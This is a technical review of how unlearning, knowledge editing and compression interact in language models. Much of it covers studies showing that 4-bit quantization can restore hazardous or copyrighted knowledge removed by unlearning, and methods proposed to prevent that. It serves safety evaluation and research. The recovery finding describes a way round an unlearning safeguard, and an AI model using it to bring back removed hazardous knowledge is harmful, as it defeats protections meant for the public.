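# Testing unlearning, knowledge editing and compression in combination

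## What editing, unlearning and compression do to a model

A large language model stores what it learned in training as weights, which are billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, that turn a prompt into a prediction of the next word. Training from scratch is expensive, so developers and users often change the weights of a finished model instead, sometimes several times. Suppose a developer wants a model to unlearn hazardous biology. The developer first trains it further until it answers questions about dangerous pathogens no better than chance. The developer then edits the model to correct a few hundred outdated facts, such as who leads which country. Last, the developer quantizes the model to 4 bits, which cuts the memory for each weight from 16 bits to 4 and shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4.

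Different people often do the unlearning, editing and compression, though one company could do all three. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, expect the company that serves a model to do the unlearning before customers can use it. Edits may come from whoever needs current or specialized answers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, mention search services that want to add breaking news to a model and companies that want to add facts about their products. Quantization suits anyone with limited hardware. *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) describes compressing an existing model to run on a small circuit board with little memory bandwidth.

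Researchers usually test each step alone. Kyle O'Brien, a co-author of the main study of these steps in combination, defended this practice in a talk that Welsh transcribed in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*. He said that someone with a new quantization method wants to isolate its effect and so changes nothing else. But he also said this falls short in practice, because a team may compress its model on the day of release and unexpectedly need to update some facts three months later. A later step can also undo an earlier one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantizing a model can restore knowledge it had unlearned.

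### Interventions, compositions and harnesses

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) provides the vocabulary for such chains. An intervention updates one targeted property of a model after training. Formally, it has four parts: an operation that produces a new model from the old one, settings that control the operation's strength, a loss (the quantity the operation is meant to minimize) and a criterion that scores the result between 0 and 1. A composition applies two or more interventions to the same model in sequence. In the arrow notation used here, MEMIT → Wanda means editing with MEMIT and then pruning with Wanda. The paper also writes compositions as nested functions, which reverse the reading order, so φ₁(φ₀(f)) applies φ₀ first.

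An evaluation harness is software that applies the interventions, runs a fixed set of tests, worded the same way each time, and records the results in one format. Li and colleagues ran their questions through an existing package, the LM Evaluation Harness, because models are sensitive to how a prompt is phrased. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used the same package to test general ability and added their own code to apply the interventions.

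*Composing Knowledge and Compression Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the framework presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), covered only editing and compression. The full version, first posted in July 2024 and published at ICLR 2025, added unlearning, for ten methods in all. Zhang and colleagues followed in October 2024 with a narrower study of unlearning followed by quantization, which added another important method, NPO.

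### Editing

The models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. Attention moves information between words, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector that represents each word. These intermediate vectors are called activations, or hidden states. An edit request names a subject, a relation and a new object, for example Michael Jordan, "plays the sport" and baseball. The edit should make the model give the new object however the question is phrased, without changing its other answers.

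Fine-tuning is the simplest way to do this. The developer shows the model the question with the new answer and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, in small steps that each make the answer a little more likely. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also uses gradient descent but freezes the original matrices. For each matrix being adapted, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. The rank, which is the number of columns in the first thin matrix, limits how complicated the change can be. Kolbeinsson and colleagues use a variant, AdaLoRA, that can assign more rank to some matrices than to others.

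MEMIT, the method of Meng and colleagues, computes most of its weight change directly. It treats the output matrix of an MLP, *W*₀, as a lookup table: a vector that encodes the subject (the key) goes in, and a vector that encodes what the model has stored about the subject comes out. Let *K*₁ hold the keys of the new facts and *M*₁ the outputs they should produce. The matrix that minimizes the squared error over the old and new pairs together is *W*₀ + Δ, with

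$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{T})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0 K_1 .$$

*R* is the current matrix's error on the new facts. *C*₀ summarizes the keys the layer already handles. It is estimated from sample text and multiplied by a constant λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ preserves old associations better but fits new ones less closely. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as a balance between preservation and memorization, and contrasts it with the older method ROME, which imposes a new fact as a strict constraint.

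MEMIT needs target outputs before it can use the formula. For each fact, it uses gradient descent to search for a hidden state at the last edited layer that would make the model give the new answer. It then edits the layers in order, from lowest to highest. Each matrix edit closes part of the remaining gap between the current hidden state and the target. MEMIT recomputes the activations before editing the next layer because each edit changes the inputs to later layers. The formula limits the change to each matrix to rank 50 for a batch of 50 facts. That rank is low for a matrix with thousands of rows, but the edit changes nearly every entry, mostly by a little.

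### Unlearning

Unlearning uses a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set, which contains material on which the model's behavior should not change. Under Zhang and colleagues' strict definition, the forget set is part of the training data, the retain set is the rest, and the ideal model behaves as if it had trained only on the retain set. Nobody can list all the training text relevant to hazardous knowledge, so Li and colleagues use a sample, such as biology papers from PubMed, and hope that the forgetting extends to the whole subject. Their retain set is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

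Most methods then minimize a sum of two losses over the model's weights θ:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}\big[L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain set}}\big[L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\big]$$

The forget loss is high while the model still reproduces the forget set. The retain loss is high when the model gets worse on the retain set, and the weight α sets how much the retain loss counts. The methods differ in which functions they use for the two losses.

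**Gradient ascent (GA)** reverses ordinary training. Its forget loss is the log-probability of the correct next word, so minimizing the loss makes that word less likely. GA has no retain loss, and because a log-probability can fall without limit, the objective has no minimum at which training would stop.

**Gradient difference (GD)** adds ordinary training on the retain set. The abbreviation is easy to confuse with gradient descent, and Zhang and colleagues call the same combination GA_GDR. They also test another retain loss, KLR, which keeps the model's next-word probabilities on retain text close to those of the original. The choice of α matters a lot for GD because the unbounded forget loss can easily outweigh the retain loss. Kolbeinsson and colleagues solved this with a large retain weight, which they report as 400 in the text but 40 in the table of settings. The search range they list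 stops at 100, so 40 is more likely.

**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** puts a brake on gradient ascent by comparing the model with its original self. For a forget text *x*, let *r* be the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to *x*, divided by the probability under the original. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta r)\big],$$

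where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Differentiating with respect to *r* gives 2σ(β*r*). At the start *r* is 0 and this equals 1, the same push as gradient ascent. As the text becomes less likely the push fades. With β at 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues use, it has dropped to about a quarter by the time *r* reaches −20. NPO has no retain loss of its own either, and Zhang and colleagues run it alone and with each of the two above.

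**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)**, introduced by Li and colleagues, leaves the output probabilities out of its objective. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains, NPO works on the model's outputs and RMU on its hidden states. RMU draws a random direction **u** once, before training, and picks a layer. For forget text it pushes the activations *h*(*x*) at that layer toward the fixed point *c***u**, where the number *c* sets the distance. For retain text it holds them near the activations of a frozen copy of the original:

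$$L_{\text{forget}} = \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x)\rVert^2$$

The later layers then receive a meaningless signal whenever the hazardous subject comes up. The required size of *c* depends on the usual size of the activations, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant that adjusts *c* accordingly.

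### Pruning and quantization

Compression is meant to reduce the storage or computation a model needs while changing its outputs as little as possible, and it does not target particular facts.

Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute size by the typical size of its input. It measures input sizes by running a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the model once. A weight of 0.2 with inputs of size 10 scores 2, and a weight of 0.5 with inputs of size 1 scores 0.5, so Wanda removes the 0.5 weight first even though it is larger. It compares scores only among weights that feed the same output of a matrix, and it doesn't change the weights it keeps. SparseGPT treats pruning as a regression problem. It looks for which weights to remove, and what values to give the rest, so that the layer's outputs change as little as possible.

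Quantization restricts weights to a few permitted values. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, takes a group of weights *w* and a number of bits *N* and computes

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}} .$$

Here Δ is the step between neighboring values. If the largest weight in the group is 0.8, the step at 4 bits is 0.1, so weights of 0.33 and 0.34 both become 0.3. At 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two weights stay distinct.

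GPTQ rounds a matrix column by column. After each column, it adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the error, using second-order information, which estimates how strongly errors in different weights affect the layer's output. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) protects the small fraction of weights that are multiplied by the largest activations. It scales these weights by a factor *s* greater than 1 before rounding and divides the matching inputs by *s* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023). The average rounding error stays at about a quarter of a step, and the step usually hardly changes, so dividing by *s* shrinks the error that reaches the output. Too large a factor widens the step for the other weights in the group, so AWQ searches for the scaling that changes the layer's outputs least. Lin and colleagues also tried storing the most important weights at high precision but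 dropped this because mixed precision is awkward for hardware, although Zhang and colleagues write that AWQ does it.

Wanda, SparseGPT, GPTQ and AWQ all use calibration text, usually general text, to estimate which weights matter. Unless the developer adds the edited facts or the forget set to that text, nothing in these methods directly favors preserving an earlier edit or unlearning step.

How much two interventions overlap in the weights they change depends on their settings. The settings below come from Kolbeinsson and colleagues' main experiments on Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers.

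| Method | Where it acts | Main setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Layers 4–8 | 25 steps |
| LoRA | Query and value matrices in the attention part | Rank 8, 70 steps |
| MEMIT | MLP output matrices, layers 4–8 | λ = 15,000 |
| GA | Last 16 layers | 50 training samples |
| GD | Last 16 layers | Retain weight 40 or 400 |
| RMU | Layer 3 | Retain weight 1,000 |
| Wanda, SparseGPT | Matrices in all layers | 25% to 75% of weights set to zero |
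| GPTQ, AWQ | Matrices in all layers | 2, 3, 4 or 8 bits |

### The test sets

Editing studies commonly use zsRE, a set of short factual questions that each give a subject and a relation and ask for the object.

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 four-choice questions written by experts. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports roughly 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Kolbeinsson and colleagues use only the biology and cybersecurity questions. A model that retains none of the relevant knowledge should score about 25%, the expected result of guessing.

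MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) tests whether a model has forgotten particular texts. One part uses BBC news articles and the other the Harry Potter novels. For the novels, the retain set is made up of fan wiki pages about the same stories, so the model has to forget the books but keep general knowledge of their world.

MMLU, a large set of four-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, is the common measure of general ability. Compression studies often report perplexity on WikiText instead, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting real text. Perplexity on WikiText is harder to interpret after RMU or GD, because both methods commonly use WikiText as their retain set, which trains the model to preserve its performance on the same kind of text as the test.

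## Why separate tests miss failures: quantizing a model after unlearning

A developer who tests an unlearned model at 16 bits and releases it at 4 bits has not tested the model that people will use. Zhang and colleagues found that, across the unlearning methods with a retain loss, models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost before they were quantized, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little. Unlike a jailbreak prompt, quantization can bring knowledge back without anyone trying to recover it.

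### The experiment

MUSE provides two fine-tuned models for each of its collections, News and Books. The original model was fine-tuned on both the forget set and the retain set, and the retrained model only on the retain set, so the retrained model's scores are those of a model never trained on the forget set. For News, both models started from Llama-2 7B, which was released before the articles were published. For Books, they started from ICLM-7B, whose training data did not include the Harry Potter novels.

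Zhang and colleagues used six methods to unlearn the forget set from the original model. They used GA and NPO, each alone and with each of two retain losses, GDR (ordinary training on the retain set) and KLR (keeping predictions on the retain set close to the original model's). They trained with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, for ten passes over the data on News and five on Books. Then they quantized every model to 8 and 4 bits with round-to-nearest. On News they also tried GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits. They left out 2 bits because it damages models too much for a useful comparison.

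The main scores use ROUGE, which measures word overlap from 0 to 100, to compare the model's generated text with a reference. To test knowledge, the model answers questions that GPT-4 wrote about the passages, and the reference is the correct answer. To test verbatim memory, the model continues a passage from its opening words, and the reference is the real continuation. The table gives the knowledge scores on the forget set, where a lower score means more forgetting.

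| Model | News, full precision | News, 8-bit | News, 4-bit | Books, full precision | Books, 8-bit | Books, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 | 59.4 | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | not tested | 36.0 | 28.9 | not tested | 24.1 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GA_GDR | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 33.7 |
| GA_KLR | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 34.6 |
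| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| NPO_GDR | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 31.9 |
| NPO_KLR | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 | 13.7 | 11.2 | 34.2 |

At 8 bits, every unlearned model stays within 5 points of its full-precision score. At 4 bits, the models from all four methods with a retain loss end up within 5 points of the original model at 4 bits. GA without a retain loss shows no such recovery because it destroyed the model, which also scores 0 on the retain set. NPO without a retain loss also scores 0 on both sets at full precision, but on News, 4-bit rounding brings its scores back up to 25.4 on the forget set and 27.9 on the retain set.

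Retain-set scores often rise after quantization as well. For GA_GDR on News, the score goes from 34.2 to 47.7, close to the 48.2 of the original model at 4 bits. Compression normally reduces a model's ability, so a gain suggests that it has undone part of the unlearning. A developer who checked only utility would misread the higher score as a good result.

Verbatim memory mostly follows the same pattern. On Books, GA_KLR rises from 13.0 to 75.6, but GA_GDR reaches only 17.9, a little above the 4-bit retrained model's 13.6. MUSE also measures privacy leakage by comparing how easily an attacker can tell forget-set texts from unseen texts in the unlearned model and in the retrained one. The ideal is 0, and a strongly negative value means the forget set still looks like training data. GA_GDR on News falls from 87.1 to −99.1, close to the original model's −99.8.

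Changing the quantizer made little difference. On News, GA_GDR scores 50.1 on forget-set knowledge with round-to-nearest, 50.7 with AWQ and 50.4 with GPTQ. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of AWQ and GPTQ to the general calibration text, but they did not try calibrating on the forget set. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, repeated the GA_GDR test on News with round-to-nearest, and the score rose from 24.3 to 49.5 after quantization. However, their unlearned model was more damaged than Zhang and colleagues' model, with almost no retain-set knowledge left at full precision.

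### How much knowledge came back

The rise from 28.9 to 50.1 for GA_GDR on News is hard to interpret alone, because 4-bit quantization also changes the two reference models. The original drops from 63.9 to 54.4, and the retrained model goes from 33.1 to 36.0. A fair comparison therefore places the 4-bit unlearned model between the 4-bit retrained model, which never had the knowledge, and the 4-bit original, which never lost it:

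$$\frac{50.1 - 36.0}{54.4 - 36.0} \approx 0.77 .$$

About 77% of the gap has returned. The same calculation at full precision gives −14%, because the unlearned model scores below the retrained one. For the other three methods with a retain loss, the share at 4 bits on News runs from 81% to 96%. On Books, the four methods range from 61% to 83%.

The retrained model, which has never read the articles, scores 36.0, partly because ROUGE counts overlapping words and partly because some answers are guessable. Without this baseline, a reader could wrongly take 50.1 out of 54.4 to mean that 92% of the knowledge is back.

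The percentage of knowledge retained also depends on the denominator. Zhang and colleagues write that GA_KLR on Books retains 13% of the original knowledge at full precision and about 89% after quantization. These figures match the verbatim scores. The 13% is 13.0 out of 99.8, the full-precision original's score, and the 89% is 75.6 out of 85.3, the 4-bit original's score. Dividing 75.6 by 99.8 instead would give 76%. The 4-bit original is the better reference for a 4-bit model, but Zhang and colleagues should state that the denominator has changed.

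Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the averages of 21% and 83%. Averaging the verbatim and knowledge ratios over both collections and all four methods with a retain loss gives about 23% and 86%, close to the published figures, if the 4-bit scores are divided by the 4-bit original's scores. Dividing them by the full-precision original's scores lowers the 86% to 62%. The recovery is large either way, but the 83% should not be read as a share of the full-precision original's knowledge.

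### Why rounding can undo unlearning

Round-to-nearest quantization maps every weight within half a step (Δ/2) of a permitted value to that value. If unlearning changes a weight but leaves it in the same interval, the quantized weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a group of weights whose largest value is 200. Real weights are far smaller, but only the ratios matter here. The step between rounded values is 200/8 = 25 at 4 bits and 200/128 = 1.5625 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, every weight from −12.5 up to 12.5 rounds to 0. They write in one sentence that a weight must change by a full step to round to a different value, and in another that it must change by half a step. The change needed depends on where the weight starts, so neither figure is a fixed threshold. At 4 bits, a weight of 12.4 must rise by 0.1 to reach the next interval,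 while a weight of −12.5 must rise by 25.

If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in its interval, a change of size δ crosses a boundary with probability

$$P = \frac{|\delta|}{\Delta} \qquad \text{for } |\delta| \le \Delta .$$

A change of 0.5 therefore alters the rounded weight with a probability of 2% at 4 bits and 32% at 8 bits.

Unlearning tends to change a model's weights only slightly because developers want to keep the rest of the model intact. MUSE uses a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for training Llama-3 8B. A retain loss further limits the changes. Mishra and Mehreen compared a GA_GDR model with the original, weight by weight. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights had not changed. After 4-bit rounding, at least 99.9% of the weights were the same in both models.

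That last figure is somewhat inflated. Mishra and Mehreen used one step for the whole model (0.268 at 4 bits) or one step for each matrix. In practice, quantizers often set a separate step for each small group of weights, so a few large weights elsewhere don't widen it. In a group whose largest weight is 0.08, the 4-bit step is 0.01, and a change of 0.00003 crosses a boundary about 0.3% of the time, so nearly all weights would still match.

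But matching weights do not fully explain the recovery. Mishra and Mehreen also found a 99% match at 8 bits, the precision at which Zhang and colleagues' models stayed unlearned. One possible reason is that rounding turns many small changes into a few large ones. A weight that crosses a boundary jumps by a whole step, so in the example above 2% of the weights jump by 25, and the average change is still 0.5. These jumps are rarer and sixteen times larger at 4 bits than at 8 bits, so they may disrupt a finely balanced update much more. This is an inference from the uniform model that the experiments do not test directly.

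Another difficulty is that MUSE's original models learned the forget set at the same learning rate as the unlearning, 10⁻⁵, over five passes. If quantization simply erased small changes, it should have erased much of this learning too. To some extent it did. On News, 4-bit rounding shrinks the gap in knowledge between the original and retrained models from 30.8 points to 18.4, and the gap in verbatim memory from 37.6 to 15.7. But most of the knowledge gap survives rounding, even though most of the unlearning is lost. The learning may have moved the weights further despite the equal learning rate, because it used a larger set of texts and had no retain loss pulling against it. Measuring both changes in the same model would show whether size is enough to explain the difference.

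### Unlearning methods meant to survive quantization

Zhang and colleagues tried making larger weight changes, in case small ones were the problem. Their method, SURE (Saliency-Based Unlearning with a Large Learning Rate), can be added to any of the methods above. SURE first measures how strongly the forget loss depends on each module, such as an attention head or an MLP, using the size of the loss gradient for that module's weights. It then updates only the highest-scoring modules, with a cutoff between the top 10% and the top 1%. The learning rate is 10⁻⁴, ten times higher than before.

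The next table shows the results on Books after 4-bit quantization.

| 4-bit model | Verbatim memory, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Retrained | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |
| GA_GDR | 17.9 | 33.7 | 51.9 |
| GA_GDR + SURE | 0.0 | 4.8 | 46.2 |
| GA_KLR | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| GA_KLR + SURE | 16.4 | 28.4 | 35.5 |
| NPO_GDR | 66.0 | 31.9 | 53.2 |
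| NPO_GDR + SURE | 0.0 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| NPO_KLR | 70.9 | 34.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO_KLR + SURE | 16.1 | 36.9 | 34.9 |

SURE removes most of the verbatim memory that quantization had restored. Its effect on knowledge is less consistent. NPO_KLR scores slightly higher with SURE than without it, and already scores 37.8 at full precision, so here SURE prevented recovery partly by forgetting less in the first place. (Without SURE, the full-precision score is 13.7 in one table of the paper and 22.7 in another.)

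SURE also lowers retain-set knowledge at 4 bits by 6 to 16 points. On TriviaQA, a test of general factual questions, GA_GDR scores 0 with SURE and 6.7 without it, even before quantization. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SURE is very sensitive to its settings and can produce unstable models.

They also tested the large learning rate without restricting updates to selected modules. GA_GDR and NPO_KLR lost all their retain-set knowledge, and GA_KLR lost nearly all of it, so the restriction matters. At full precision, however, NPO_GDR forgot more without the restriction and kept more of the retain set, though it did worse on general tests.

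QUAIL tries to make unlearning survive through the model's outputs instead. Before a model chooses a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Mishra and Mehreen add a loss that pushes the logits on forget-set text away from those of the original model:

$$L_{\text{QUAIL}} = \text{average over all words of}\; \max(0,\; m - |d|)$$

Here *d* is how far a word's logit has moved from its original value, and *m* is the required distance. The loss reaches zero once every logit has moved by at least *m*. Mishra and Mehreen set *m* to 0.5, half of an assumed rounding step of 1.0.

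A logit depends on billions of weights, so very small weight changes can move it a long way if they work in the same direction. It therefore doesn't follow that large changes in the logits require weight changes large enough to survive rounding, as Mishra and Mehreen claim. In their own run, plain GA_GDR removed all verbatim memory at full precision with an average weight change of 0.00003. They also chose the value of 1.0 by experiment, as a stand-in with no direct link to the quantizer's step.

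The results on News do not support the paper's claim that QUAIL preserves forgetting. After 4-bit quantization, the setting that Mishra and Mehreen single out scores 35.0 on verbatim memory and 49.7 on knowledge. Plain GA_GDR scores 24.4 and 49.5 at 4 bits, and the original model scores 36.2 and 54.4. Their setting is worse than plain GA_GDR on verbatim memory and no better on knowledge. They picked it partly because its privacy leakage is near 0 at full precision, but at 4 bits this falls to −99.8, the same as the original model's. Their best setting for 4-bit knowledge scores 47.4, about 2 points below plain GA_GDR, and all the runs use one random seed.

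Anyone reproducing QUAIL should also check the code against the paper. The formula multiplies the retain loss by 1 − α, which is negative for two of the three values of α that Mishra and Mehreen searched (5 and 20). Two rows of results with different settings are identical to four decimal places at 4 bits. They say the method needs extra memory for the original logits, extra computation and a search for settings, which change with the dataset.

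*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The method first looks for the layers whose MLPs store facts. It adds noise to a question so that the model gets it wrong, then restores one component's activations at a time and records how much of the right answer's probability returns. It uses these scores to pick a few neighboring layers, four in the main tests, and changes only the output matrices of their MLPs. The forget loss turns the hidden states for forget-set text away from their original direction. Before each update, KUDA removes the parts of the gradient that would most affect retain-set text.

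Fang and colleagues then quantized the unlearned models in the same way as Zhang and colleagues, and the knowledge did not return in any of these tests. On Books, forget-set knowledge went from 26.7 at 16 bits to 29.3 at 8 bits and 16.7 at 4 bits, while verbatim memory stayed below 2. On WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, Llama-3.1 8B scored 26.3% before quantization and 25.2% at 4 bits, and Qwen3 8B went from 27.1% to 25.6%.

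Utility falls at 4 bits. On Books, retain-set knowledge drops from 62.0 to 48.0, and Llama-3.1's MMLU accuracy drops from 60.6% to 52.9%. Fang and colleagues did not quantize the original models for comparison, but Zhang and colleagues did for MUSE. Their original Books model lost about 16 points, compared with 14 for KUDA, so quantization alone probably explains the loss on Books. Llama-3.1 has no such control, and its WMDP score may be lower at 4 bits partly because the whole model got worse.

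On News, KUDA scores 0.4 on forget-set knowledge at 4 bits, while the 4-bit retrained model scores 36.0. The retrained model never saw the forget-set articles but still answers many of the questions at least partly right, so KUDA suppresses more than what the original model learned from those articles. This counts against KUDA if the goal is to match a retrained model, but less so if the goal is to block hazardous answers.

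KUDA takes fairly little compute. On two L40 graphics cards, ten passes with Llama-3.1 took 1 hour 37 minutes, compared with 1 hour 16 minutes for RMU and 4 hours 32 minutes for GA. Finding the right layers adds about three hours, but only once per model. The method also has two main settings to tune.

### Why RMU's results differ between studies

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also quantized unlearned models, and one of their results seems to conflict with the recovery on MUSE. After 4-bit AWQ, their RMU model still scores 0.29 on WMDP, close to chance. When Zhang and colleagues applied RMU to Books, quantization raised forget-set knowledge from 0.0 to 29.3 and verbatim memory from 14.2 to 50.5.

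Zhang and colleagues write that the earlier study by Kolbeinsson and colleagues reached different conclusions because it overlooked utility. That explanation is weak, because the earlier study measured utility with MMLU, and RMU has a retain loss.

The RMU model tested on Books was already broken before quantization, much like the NPO model on News. It scored 0 on both the retain set and the forget set, and quantization partly repaired it. RMU can do better on Books, since Fang and colleagues produced an RMU model that scored 58.4 on the retain set, though it scored 30.9 on the forget set. They did not report how quantization affects that model.

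The form of the questions may also matter. In WMDP the model chooses among four answers, whereas in MUSE it writes its own, and the two formats can give very different results for the same model. Zhang and colleagues' broken RMU model scored 36.5 on the multiple-choice test TruthfulQA, above the original's 33.6, but 0 on TriviaQA, where it had to write the answers. A low WMDP score after quantization therefore doesn't guarantee that the model would fail to write out the hazardous knowledge. But picking an answer from a list is usually easier than producing it, so a score near chance is reasonably good evidence that little knowledge has returned.

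Another difference is how the models learned the material. The MUSE models learned their texts in a short round of fine-tuning, while a model picks up hazardous biology from many sources during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that quantization can also bring back pretrained knowledge, though the amount depends on the unlearning method. They used RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning facts about 200 famous people, which models learn in pretraining. After unlearning with GA, the score on questions about these people rose from 27.6 to 49.3 with 4-bit quantization, compared with 76.4 for the original full-precision model. With NPO, it rose only from 36.1 to 42.7.

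The size and location of the weight changes look like the most promising explanation. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied RMU at layer 3 of a 32-layer model. An update confined to a small part of the model may have to change each weight there more, which would help it survive rounding. KUDA also confines its changes to a few matrices, and its unlearning survived quantization with both written and multiple-choice answers and with both fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge, so the question format or the origin of the knowledge probably can't explain the results alone. But KUDA differs from GA and NPO in its loss as well as in which weights it changes, and confining the update did not prevent the RMU model from failing on Books. A better test would start from an RMU model with its utility intact, measure how far its weights moved, and ask it the same hazardous questions in both formats before and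 after 4-bit quantization, with the quantized original model as a control.

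## What to measure in each run

Every run should go through the same tests, whichever interventions it contains, because a step often lowers a score that nobody expected it to change. For example, someone compressing a model would not normally test what it knows about pathogens, and someone removing that knowledge would not normally check whether earlier factual edits still hold. Each run needs at least seven measurements: edit success, generalization to rephrased questions, the effect on unrelated answers, forget-set knowledge, utility, fluency and model size. Runs that include unlearning should also test whether the removed knowledge can be recovered, and runs on a chat model should test its refusals.

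### How single scores mislead

Before combining interventions, Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied each one alone to Llama-3 8B and scored the result on every metric. The table shows some of their results. Locality is their score for unrelated answers, and they measured perplexity on WikiText.

| Model | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | WMDP | MMLU | Perplexity | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
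| Original | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 5.54 | 16 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 5.57 | 16 |
| MEMIT | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 5.57 | 16 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 19.25 | 16 |
| GA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.50 | infinite | 16 |
| GD | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 4.48 | 16 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 5.56 | 16 |
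| Wanda, 75% pruned | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 257.46 | 4.75 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 9.97 | 4.25 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 5.91 | 4.25 |

Measuring MMLU alongside WMDP shows whether a low WMDP score comes from unlearning or from a general loss of ability. Pruning 75% of the weights with Wanda gives a WMDP score of 0.26, which is lower than RMU's and close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. But its MMLU score is 0.23, so its results are about what guessing would give on both benchmarks. GD has the same WMDP score and still gets 0.52 on MMLU.

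Small differences from the floor can matter. On 3,260 four-choice questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 0.008, so a score of 0.26 is consistent with guessing, but RMU's 0.29 is not. That doesn't prove the RMU model remembers anything dangerous, since a model can sometimes rule out an implausible option without knowing the subject. On MUSE, the floor is the retrained model's score rather than 0.

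Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, combine forgetting and utility in one unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{(\text{WMDP}_{\text{before}} - \text{WMDP}_{\text{after}}) - (\text{utility}_{\text{before}} - \text{utility}_{\text{after}})}{\text{WMDP}_{\text{before}} - \text{WMDP}_{\text{chance}}}$$

A score of 1 means the model performs at chance on the hazardous questions and has lost no utility. The original model scores 0. With MMLU as the only measure of utility, the figures in the table give 0.73 for RMU, 0.67 for GD and −0.21 for the pruned model. The score is useful for choosing between settings, but a log should also record its components, because a low score could mean either poor forgetting or a broken model.

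MMLU has blind spots too. LoRA editing leaves it at 0.61, almost unchanged, while perplexity more than triples. Perplexity comes from the probabilities *p* that the model gives to each of the *n* tokens (words or word fragments) in a real text:

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

A perplexity of 5.54 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 18%. At a perplexity of 19.25, that probability is about 5%. MMLU only tests which of four options the model prefers, so a model can still rank the options correctly while getting much worse at producing text. GA is the extreme case, with an MMLU score of 0.50 and infinite perplexity. The two 4-bit models tie on MMLU, although GPTQ's perplexity is 9.97 and AWQ's is 5.91.

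Perplexity can also mislead in the other direction. GD's perplexity of 4.48 is better than the original model's 5.54, but GD also used WikiText as its retain set. Che and colleagues ran GD with the same retain set on the chat version of Llama-3 8B, then had the model write long answers to MT-Bench questions. Its MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its MMLU score fell only from 0.64 to 0.52. A fluency test should therefore use text from a source that no intervention trained on, and include some answers that the model writes.

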